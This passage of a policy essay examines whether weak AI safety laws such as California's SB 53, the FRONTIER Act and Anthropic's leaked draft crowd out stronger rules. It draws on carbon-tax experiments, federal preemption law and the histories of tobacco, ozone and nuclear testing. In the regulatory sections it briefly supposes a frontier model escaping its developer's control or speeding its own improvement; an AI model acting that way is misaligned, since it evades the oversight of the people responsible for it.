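| Costly tax, green-energy default | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Costly tax, unrelated pension default | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Social security, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
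| Policy-school alumni, carbon tax | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Policy-school alumni, social security | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| Final experiment, order varied | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Support fell in all nine comparisons where the default addressed the same problem as the stronger policy, but chance could explain the fall in four of them. The closest repeat of the first experiment had twice as many participants and found a drop about half as large. Across the seven carbon-tax comparisons with a green-energy default, support dropped by about 14 percentage points on average. The default probably does reduce support under these conditions, but the fall from 70 to 55 percent is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

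The pension default helps to explain the result because it did not reduce support for the carbon tax, as it should have done if people simply disliked passing two policies at once. Hearing about the tax first also did not reduce support for the green-energy default, which stayed at about 86 percent regardless of order.

Policy expertise did little to prevent this effect. The alumni came from Carnegie Mellon University's public policy school, and more than half had held a job that influenced policy, but they were still much less likely to support the carbon tax if they had first considered the default. They also rated the default as slightly more effective than the tax. Only 641 of the 4,455 alumni invited completed the survey, so the respondents may not represent policy professionals in general.

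### Believing that enough has been done

Participants in the first experiment also thought the default would reduce pollution about as much as the tax, although the tax would reduce it much more. People who think the two are about equally effective have little reason to accept the higher prices that come with the tax.

*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies* (Raimi, 2021) reviews other evidence for this explanation, which researchers call perceived sufficiency. In an experiment by the political scientist Seth Werfel, people who filled in a checklist of the energy they saved at home became less supportive of a higher carbon tax. The effect was strongest among those who thought voluntary savings were making enough progress towards climate goals.

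People may support a larger measure less because they overestimate what a small one achieves. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein tested this in their final experiment by telling one group that green-energy defaults move only a fraction of customers to renewable plans, that home electricity causes a small part of total emissions, and that the policy would therefore have very little impact. Support for the tax was 72 percent in this group, compared with 60 percent among people who considered the default first without this information. Support for the default was 79 percent with the information and 82 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

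Another group learned that a government could use the tax's revenue to cut other taxes, and 73 percent of them supported the tax. So support for a stronger measure can also recover if people see that it costs less than they feared.

Even participants who knew that the tax was more effective were less willing to pass it when the default was available, so mistaken beliefs can't be the whole explanation. People may want a painless solution to exist and avoid thinking hard about whether it works. That is more difficult when someone has just told them that it does little. Raimi reports a similar result for geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming). Learning about it can reduce support for cutting emissions, but telling people that it can't solve climate change on its own weakens or removes that effect.

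Politicians sometimes admit the limits of AI laws, as Governor Newsom did when he conceded that SB 53 doesn't do enough. The climate experiments suggest that an advocacy group could endorse a transparency law while admitting its limits, without losing much support for it. A bill's sponsors have less reason to be this frank, since they want credit for solving a problem. They can also dispute any low estimate of an AI law's effect, because that effect is much harder to calculate than the emissions from home electricity.

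The reasons given for a small measure may also affect support for larger ones. According to Raimi, appeals to buy efficient appliances for the sake of the environment can increase support for environmental policies, whereas appeals to save money can reduce it. Similarity between the small and large measures also seems to help. Encouraging students to recycle plastic made them less willing to support a fund for a campus nature reserve, which has little obvious connection to recycling. A transparency law might therefore do less to weaken support for larger measures if it is presented as one step against catastrophic risk than if it is presented as a way to keep the American AI industry competitive, though this is a guess from climate research.

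### When companies act first

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether firms' voluntary environmental programmes reduce support for government regulation. They told voters, activists and government officials about such programmes, and found that relatively modest ones made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. Because officials and activists influence laws more directly than most voters do, this is better evidence about policymaking than a survey of voters alone.

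The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. An earlier version, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part. That makes sense, because a law still has an obvious purpose if half the industry ignores the voluntary programme. The White House accord, which six leading AI companies signed together, looks more like an industry-wide programme than a single company's safety framework does.

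*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey of 1,564 people in Switzerland, where a national referendum had raised the question of regulating Swiss companies' conduct abroad. About 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Voluntary action by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

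Adding outside auditors to voluntary commitments makes a company's promises more credible, so it might also make the public less interested in binding rules. The public could be right to lose interest if the auditors are good enough to make a law unnecessary.

Company action can also increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies on practices such as selling cage-free eggs and managing forests sustainably. They reasoned that a company's announcement might either convince people that companies have the problem under control or signal that the problem deserves a law. The results suggested that an announcement can raise support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics.

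The two sets of findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already begun to do. The earlier work, as they describe it, covered rules such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks, which goes far beyond a modest voluntary programme. Voluntary action may therefore increase support for a law that requires the same thing and reduce support for one that goes further. If so, AI companies' published frameworks would have made it easier to pass a law like SB 53 but harder to pass one that includes a power to block models. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation on AI.

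### Later studies and average effects

Small measures might also compete with large ones for attention. In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments on climate change, retirement savings and public health with 1,800 people. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, and others learned about taxes and mandates. The first group was more likely to propose policies aimed at individuals, to hold individuals responsible for the problem, and to donate to an organisation that educates individuals instead of one seeking wider reform. The donations are useful evidence because they go beyond stated opinions.

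Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* and found no such effect. They began with 303 people in Iran and 308 Australian students. Each participant rated ten climate policies, and the number aimed at individuals varied from two to eight. The mix made no significant difference to support for government climate policies or to how responsible people thought the government was.

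A follow-up experiment with about 625 members of the Australian public used a stronger contrast. Some people rated eight individual measures, others rated eight systemic ones, and a third group took a science quiz. Again, support did not change. With around 200 people in each group, this experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the average in the carbon-tax experiments, whereas the earlier samples could easily have missed it.

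The Australian result also counts against the simplest version of perceived sufficiency. Reading about individual measures didn't weaken participants' support for systemic ones, even though they rated the two as about equally effective and said that individual action somewhat reduced the need for systemic policies.

But Ghasemi and colleagues did not directly repeat the carbon-tax experiments. Their participants rated a list of policies and then answered general questions, instead of deciding whether to pass a particular tax with a particular alternative beside it. A legislator voting on an AI bill probably faces a choice more like the one in the carbon-tax experiments. Ghasemi and colleagues also suggest that participants in *Costly Distractions*, who had to write down their own policy ideas, may have copied the kind they had just read about. Differences between countries may also help explain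 the different results.

Other researchers have studied whether adopting one environmentally friendly habit makes people more or less likely to adopt another, an effect psychologists call spillover. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 results from 22 studies. On average, a first green habit slightly increased people's intention to take up a second, by 0.17 standard deviations. The average effects on actual behaviour and on support for policies were tiny, at −0.03 and −0.01 standard deviations respectively.

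*More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) updated that analysis with data on 26,613 participants. It found strong evidence of no average spillover on behaviour and at most a small positive effect on intentions, but did not analyse support for policies. Both meta-analyses mostly cover people who acted themselves, for example by saving energy. Someone who recycles may come to see herself as an environmentalist and want stricter laws, but hearing that the government has passed a minor law gives a voter no such reason to change. The average may also be near zero because positive effects in some studies offset negative effects in others.

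A small measure could even make people more willing to support a larger one. People who have agreed to a small request tend to agree more readily to a bigger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein raise the possibility that nudges might work this way, but leave the question to other researchers. The effect concerns one person who receives two requests, so it applies most naturally to a legislator who votes for a weak AI law and later faces a vote on a strong one, and less to a voter who agreed to neither.

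These results don't support a general rule that small measures reduce demand for large ones. Crowding out seems most likely when people consider both measures at the same time, see them as solutions to the same problem, and believe the small one will solve most of it.

### AI headlines and concern about risks

The largest relevant experiments on AI tested a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, conducted between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated whether AI could cause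 various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The larger third experiment showed no such difference. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

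This is fairly good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm at once. But it measures concern about risks, and someone can stay just as concerned about a risk while wanting less done about it. Suppose a voter who is very worried about AI-designed viruses hears that companies must now publish safety frameworks. She may still think an engineered epidemic would be terrible, but conclude that the government is dealing with it. Her answers to Hoes and Gilardi's questions would stay the same even if she stopped supporting a power to block dangerous models.

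Attention to an issue can also fall while concern about it does not. Ghasemi and colleagues cite research from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the public and the media paid less attention to climate change but people remained as concerned about it as before. Legislators have limited time, so they may drop an issue that voters still consider serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention.

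Surveys on AI regulation come somewhat closer to the question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in seven countries judged invented packages of rules with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority and international rules to national ones, though Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies. An earlier survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both softer and stronger AI regulation.

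The same people therefore often support both weak and strong rules, which suggests that they don't see the two as opposites. But passing the weak rule could still lower their support for the strong one, because they may feel less need for it. To test this, researchers have to vary whether the weak rule exists.

### From survey answers to legislatures

A survey can detect only some of the ways one measure hinders another. It can test whether people feel that enough has been done, and perhaps whether their attention has moved elsewhere, but not whether advocates have spent their budget on the weak law or whether that law's text forbids the strong one.

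Even a real fall in public support may have little effect on a strong law's chance of passing. Suppose the weak law in the earlier worked example cut public support for the strong one by 14 percentage points, the average in the carbon-tax comparisons. Each lost point of support would have to lower the strong law's chance of passing by about a quarter of a point to reach the break-even of 3.4 points. That might happen if legislators were watching the polls closely, but each point of support could matter far less on a technical bill that most voters have never heard of.

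Support can also fall without changing which side has a majority. More than half of the participants in the first carbon-tax experiment still supported the tax when the default was available. A smaller shift could matter more in a legislature if it happened among a few members whose votes decided the outcome.

The experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a short description. Outside the laboratory, supporters of a strong law would keep making their case after a weak law passed and point out what it left undone, while opponents would say that the new law needed time to work. Either side's arguments might change the result, and a new accident could make both irrelevant. The experiments therefore need to be checked against past campaigns, although those lack control groups.

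### The missing AI experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a weak AI measure reduces support for a strong one. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would ask everyone whether they supported a law that let officials block a dangerous AI model, but would first randomly assign them to one of five groups:

- One group would read only about the blocking power.
- Another would learn beforehand that companies must now publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
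- A third would learn the same, along with an honest estimate of how little those duties reduce the risk.
- A fourth would learn that all the leading companies had voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors.
- The last would learn about a new law on an unrelated subject, such as pensions.

If 60 percent of people supported the blocking power to begin with, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points. That makes about 7,500 in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Detecting a fall of three points would take more than 4,000 people in each group.

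The researchers should measure actions as well as opinions. Participants could choose whether to send a message to their representative, or divide a donation between a group that campaigns for transparency and one that campaigns for stopping powers. The researchers could ask the same questions again a month later to see whether any effect lasted. They should also run a version with legislators' staff, who are harder to recruit but much more directly involved in the decision.

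The third group's results would matter most to advocates. Support for the blocking power might fall among people who had only heard about the transparency law, but not among those who had also learned how little it does. Advocates could then keep backing such laws and reduce the risk of complacency by being frank about their limits. If support fell in both groups, frankness would not be enough, and advocates would have a stronger reason to campaign for the blocking power first.

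## When a weak law blocks a stronger one

A weak law can block a stronger one by forbidding it, without changing anyone's mind. In the United States this usually happens through preemption. Valid federal law overrides state law, so Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject. It can also let them go further than the federal rule, which is then called a floor. A federal rule that states may not exceed is called a ceiling.

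How much a federal bill requires of companies does not determine how much state law it preempts. Congress could require companies to publish one document a year and forbid states to ask for anything more, much as it did with warnings on cigarette packets in 1965. It could also impose heavy duties and let states add to them. The preemption clause can therefore matter more than the duties a bill's sponsors announce.

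Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in a November 2025 memo that SB 53 as a national standard would lack a systematic check that companies keep their commitments, a minimum standard for those commitments, an agency that can update the rules, and any emergency power. A company could say in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 also wouldn't require a company to reduce a serious danger it found in a model already in use. California can fix these faults by passing another law, but no state could if Congress made SB 53 a ceiling on state rules.

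### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would supply most of what ARI found missing. Its duties grow with a company's size. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model of that kind and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in over $50 million in the past three years must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does.

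The largest companies, with $10 billion in AI spending and over $5 billion in revenue over the same period, must also hire an evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, including those for models the company uses only internally, and reports to the company and the government at the same time. The company chooses its evaluator, but the government must revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the company ignored the advice.

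The bill sets no direct penalty for ignoring that advice, though the new Under Secretary could write rules on when a company has to act on it. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order suspending its development, release or internal use without court approval. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and until a final order replaces it, courts can hear only constitutional challenges. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it based on new findings. Disobeying an order can cost a company $10 million a day.

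The bill also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. If the models involved were above the compute threshold, it would probably have covered the hack of Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not.

### What the states would lose

In return, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, apply general laws that don't target AI developers, and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules.

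This is close to what Bullock had called a very reasonable compromise, in which states give up their laws on audits, transparency and incidents in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects. The earlier Great American AI Act went much further and would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. No existing preemption law contains that phrase, so nobody could be sure how much state law the courts would strike down.

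The FRONTIER Act could end California's incident reporting duty months before the federal replacement began. Its preemption clause has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. But the Under Secretary would have six months to set up incident reporting, and companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks. California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the clause targets.

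The clause on incidents also stops states from requiring reports about any AI model, while the federal duty that would replace state requirements covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold, according to figures that Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in December. If one of them escaped Anthropic's control, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require a report, and states couldn't require one either.

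California's November recommendations show what states could still do under the ban. The ban would cover the proposal to widen incident reporting, but not a power to shut down a model in an emergency or a cap on using AI to develop more powerful AI. California could probably also set safety standards, but it couldn't require companies to hire an outside body to certify that they met them. The permitted measures might still be challenged in court, because judges sometimes strike down state rules that obstruct a federal scheme even when no clause in the federal law mentions them.

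The FRONTIER Act would also limit federal officials. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the act, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised or vindictive orders, but the response to such a risk would depend heavily on how well the emergency procedure works.

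### Anthropic's draft

The draft that Anthropic circulated has a similar outline, but its stopping power is much weaker and its limits on the states are broader. The table combines the bill's text with Hashim and Stanciuc's accounts of the draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The government licenses them and sets minimum requirements. | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. |
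| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department issues an order, and a court can review it later. | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court. |
| Tighter rules later | The Under Secretary can raise the requirements for frameworks and evaluators. | The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. |
| Limits on states | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reporting. | Similar limits, and state legislatures and courts can't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. |

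Bullock expects that, without licences, evaluators will compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court procedure could be slow, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

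The last row of the table is the clearest case of crowding out in the dispute. California could pass a law today that lets a state official suspend a dangerous model, though companies would no doubt challenge it. Anthropic's draft would stop the state from passing such a law, and the only replacement would be a federal power that is hard to use.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage figures as the draft, which weakens the argument that the Act is better because the draft sets too high a threshold for blocking a model. The draft is also better in some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Congress could add these to the FRONTIER Act without accepting the rest of the draft.

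Hashim warns that the draft could close the policy window, because only Congress could then strengthen the rules, and Congress would lose interest after passing the bill. The first claim follows from the draft's text. The second is plausible but much less certain, since another serious incident could bring legislators back to the subject.

### After the leak

Anthropic retreated quickly. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had said in June that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals. In an October statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Cimino promised to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the damage threshold, which Anthropic had taken from California law.

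Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then went further by proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the principles' approach to state law as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", and describes another proposal, a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their successors.

On December 7, Amodei admitted the draft's preemption language had been too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the draft. He said some congressional offices had asked for legislative language and that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document. He also promised to lobby personally for AI rules in the coming months.

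The full post appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to supporting mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, a waiting period to slow AI self-improvement, and a power to block unsafe models. He wrote that federal preemption should be "mainly" a floor, which leaves room for a ceiling on some subjects. Anthropic does not seem to have published a revised draft, so it isn't yet possible to check how much its position has changed.

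So far, the draft hasn't displaced a stronger law. The FRONTIER Act had made little progress even before the leak. As of September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill after July 23, when the House referred it to two committees. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses.

### The case for preemption

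The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform rules to avoid what Ripon Advance calls "a patchwork of state regulations". Rep. Obernolte's office promises developers "a single, clear national standard". For now the savings would be modest because the three state laws on frontier models are so similar. A company that reports an incident within 72 hours to satisfy New York has also met California's 15-day deadline. But costs would rise if states began to require different tests or auditors, and satisfying several regulators would leave staff less time for safety work.

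Bullock argues more convincingly that the federal government can do things that states can't. The company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed rules, and could set a minimum standard and revise it if its leaders wanted to. But Bullock admits that the current Commerce Secretary has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

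Congress may also be unable to pass any federal AI law without preemption. Obernolte had supported an earlier attempt to override most state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. He spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Trahan agreed. In exchange, he accepted federal duties he might otherwise have opposed.

Whether to accept a preemption clause depends on how much it improves a bill's chances. Suppose a federal bill has a 30 percent chance of passing with the clause and a 10 percent chance without it, and that the effects of federal and state laws would add together if both were in force. Someone who wants to reduce risk should accept the clause only if the state laws it blocks, including future ones, would achieve less than two thirds as much as the federal law. If the bill's chance without the clause were 20 percent, the limit would fall to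 one third. If the bill had no chance without the clause, the federal law would only have to achieve more than the state laws it replaced.

The November elections may have raised the chance of passing a bill without preemption, which weakens the case for accepting preemption. There is still a case for it, because President Trump can veto a bill and Republican senators can block most legislation.

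### Reading a bill

A reader can learn a lot about whether a bill would block stronger measures by checking a few parts of its text.

A federal bill sets a ceiling if it says that no state may "adopt or enforce" rules on a subject, and a floor if it preserves stricter state laws. The bill's definitions and starting dates matter as much as that clause. Other sections can also limit state law. The FRONTIER Act's section on evaluators, for example, protects them from nearly all state lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed.

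The FRONTIER Act limits how far an agency can tighten it. The Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, but can raise, not lower, the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. Raising them would exempt more models and companies. If more efficient training made a lower compute threshold necessary, only Congress could set one.

The Great American AI Act's preemption clause would have lasted three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. Without an end date, opponents of stricter rules can keep the states out by preventing a vote in Congress, whereas with one they would eventually have to get Congress to extend the preemption. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause could still be the better one, since three years without state rules on AI development might cover the most dangerous period.

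Working out what laws would exist without the bill requires a forecast of what the states and the next Congress would do, not just a reading of the bill's text. That forecast can change while a bill is waiting for a vote. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July, a ban on state incident-reporting rules would have overridden a California rule that did not cover the Hugging Face hack. If the legislature adopts the November recommendations, the same ban would override a much better rule.

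## What past campaigns on tobacco, ozone, nuclear testing and air travel show

The first AI safety laws are too new for anyone to know whether they will lead to stronger ones or take their place, but the effects of older campaigns have had decades to emerge. Governments responded to smoking, ozone loss and nuclear fallout by adopting a prominent first measure each time while a stronger one was under discussion. The fourth case, aircraft hijacking, provides little evidence about crowding out, but it allows a clear comparison between two measures against the same harm.

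### Cigarette warnings

In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking was a health hazard. Eleven days later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising, proposed a blunt warning for every cigarette packet and advertisement (*Smoking Control Policies*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report). The FTC issued its rule that June.

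Congress replaced the FTC's rule in 1965 with a weaker law. Packets had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health", but advertisements needed no warning, and no state could require more. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* attributes both the mild wording and the limit on the states to lobbying by tobacco companies. This is a clear case of a weak law displacing a stronger measure, because the FTC had already issued its rule. However, the companies might have defeated that rule in court.

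The law barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements, but only until mid-1969. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009), the FTC proposed such a warning just before the deadline. Congress then strengthened the packet warning but extended the bar on the FTC for two more years. It also barred the states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time with no end date. The Supreme Court later relied on that clause to strike down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor cigarette advertisements near schools and playgrounds. The deadline made Congress revisit the subject, but the states ended up with less power than before. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act could have led to the same result.

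How much these losses mattered depends on what the blocked measures would have achieved. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (Wilson, Avila Tang and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 84 studies that each tried to isolate the effect of a single policy.

| Policy | Studies | Evidence on size of effect | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices through taxes | 35 | Strong | A 10 percent price rise cut the share of young people who smoke by 1 to 14 percent. For adults, results ranged from a 4.5 percent fall to a 1 percent rise. |
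| Smoking bans in public places | 29 | Moderate | Smoking in Saskatoon, Canada, fell from 24.1 to 18.2 percent of people in a year, but many national bans had no clear effect. |
| Mass media campaigns | 19 | Moderate | Most studies of young people found the odds of starting to smoke 20 to 40 percent lower. |
| Advertising bans | 5 | Insufficient | Results conflicted. |
| Warning labels | 4 | Insufficient | Neither study of smoking rates found a significant fall. |

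"Insufficient" means that nobody has measured the effect well, so labels may do more than the table suggests. But the original American label probably did very little. A 1967 FTC report to Congress, described in *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns*, found that the label had not affected consumption and that sales had risen in the first two months after it appeared.

The law therefore blocked measures of uncertain value but left the states free to use the three with better evidence: media campaigns against smoking, higher cigarette taxes, and restrictions on smoking in public places. Many states adopted the last two. The law did crowd out other measures, but those may have been small too.

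The labels may have done more harm by protecting tobacco companies from lawsuits than through the loss of the advertising rules. *Compromise or Capitulation?* argues that they gave the companies an important defence, since a company could say that the packet had warned the smoker, and that the companies came out ahead in the long run. The historian Allan Brandt, quoted by Friedman on the History Channel's website, takes a more favourable view. He considers the 1965 rules very weak but thinks they proved that the political system could regulate a powerful industry. That may have encouraged later reformers in Congress, but it probably mattered less to the cities and counties that led the way on smoking bans, since they didn't need Congress to act first.

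Congress's ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio, which took effect in 1971, looked tougher than the label but may have done more damage. From 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had to donate airtime to anti-smoking messages, and cigarette consumption per adult fell in every year the messages ran. The ban ended that obligation. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, another chapter of the 1989 report, cites an estimate that the advertisements had raised consumption by 95 cigarettes per person a year and the messages had lowered it by 531. By that estimate, removing both would have raised consumption by 436 cigarettes. Other economists found no sign that the ban backfired, and some concluded that such bans reduce smoking slightly. None of the studies could measure the effect on children who grew up without seeing cigarettes advertised on television.

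It is also hard to tell how much of the long decline in smoking was due to any law. According to an estimate in the same chapter, Americans would have smoked 79 to 89 percent more cigarettes per adult in 1987 without the whole anti-smoking campaign since 1964. Most of that difference came from publicity about the dangers, and much less from price changes. Three studies found lower consumption in places with more smoking restrictions, but none concluded that the restrictions were the cause, and restrictions are easier to pass where fewer people smoke.

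### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974, scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The National Academy of Sciences reported in September 1976 that the government would probably have to restrict CFCs in sprays eventually, but that waiting two years for better information would do no serious harm. Within a month, federal agencies began announcing plans to phase CFCs out of sprays anyway, according to Resources, a policy magazine.

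The phase-out began in October 1978. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had expected it to affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion spray cans sold in the United States each year. The phase-out covered only CFCs that pushed the product out of the can. Manufacturers could still use CFCs in refrigerators and as solvents or active ingredients in sprays.

Spray makers had already made much of the move away from CFCs before the ban. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that sprays released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977. Even if the ban had eliminated every remaining pound, it would account for less than 60 percent of the total reduction. Its share would be smaller still if releases would have kept falling without it. But some companies may have switched early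 because they expected the ban.

According to a popular account, the ban made people think the problem was solved, so the other uses of CFCs escaped regulation for nearly a decade. The dates fit at first sight, since EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists no action between March 1978, when the agencies ordered the ban, and September 1987.

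But officials had not lost interest. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, records that in April 1980 the EPA announced that the United States intended to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels. That October the agency published plans for further rules. Regulators would hardly have proposed a much broader measure two years after the spray ban if the ban had convinced them that they had done enough. The plans stalled after Ronald Reagan, who wanted less regulation, became president in January 1981.

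Public complacency could still have made the new rules easier to abandon, since voters had seen CFCs disappear from their deodorant and couldn't see the gas in their refrigerators. CFCs were also harder to replace in their remaining uses than in sprays, for which manufacturers already had other gases and mechanical pumps. Any of these explanations would produce the same gap in the chronology.

International action on ozone is much better evidence that a small measure can lead to larger ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up cooperation on research into ozone loss but did not require any cuts in CFCs. Two years later, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to cut their production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. The parties strengthened the protocol in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. After these changes,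 developed countries were committed to ending CFC production by 1996. EarthSky, a science news site, reports projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition between 2050 and 2070.

The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, announced in 1985, would have pushed governments to act whether or not they had signed the Vienna Convention. But they made later cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals by amending the Montreal Protocol, so they didn't have to negotiate a new treaty each time the science became more alarming. A weak AI law seems more likely to work as a stepping stone if someone can tighten it in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would partly allow this, since an official could raise its safety requirements but not extend them to more models.

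### Nuclear tests

In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout around the world and drew large protests, especially in England. A study of 300,000 baby teeth in Missouri added to the pressure, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) Signed*. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them to continue underground.

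Countries continued nuclear testing underground on a large scale after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, of which 528 were in the atmosphere. Nearly all the rest were underground, most of them after the treaty. The United Nations puts the underground share of Cold War tests at 75 percent.

Moving the tests underground was a large measure against fallout, because a fully contained underground explosion releases almost none. Some underground tests did leak, and two countries that hadn't signed the treaty kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout would probably have dropped somewhat even without a treaty, since 1962 had been the busiest year of testing ever. The treaty was a small measure against the arms race, because the three countries could go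 on testing new weapons underground.

Governments signed the partial test ban after talks on a complete ban had failed, which counts against the criticism that settling for the partial ban lost them the chance of a complete one. Negotiators had been discussing a complete ban since 1958, but the Americans feared that without inspections the Soviet Union could hide small underground tests. In an interview published by ADST (2016), an association that records diplomats' memories, an American participant recalled that his side would not accept any plan without on-site inspection. President Kennedy tried again in 1962 and 1963, but the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*.

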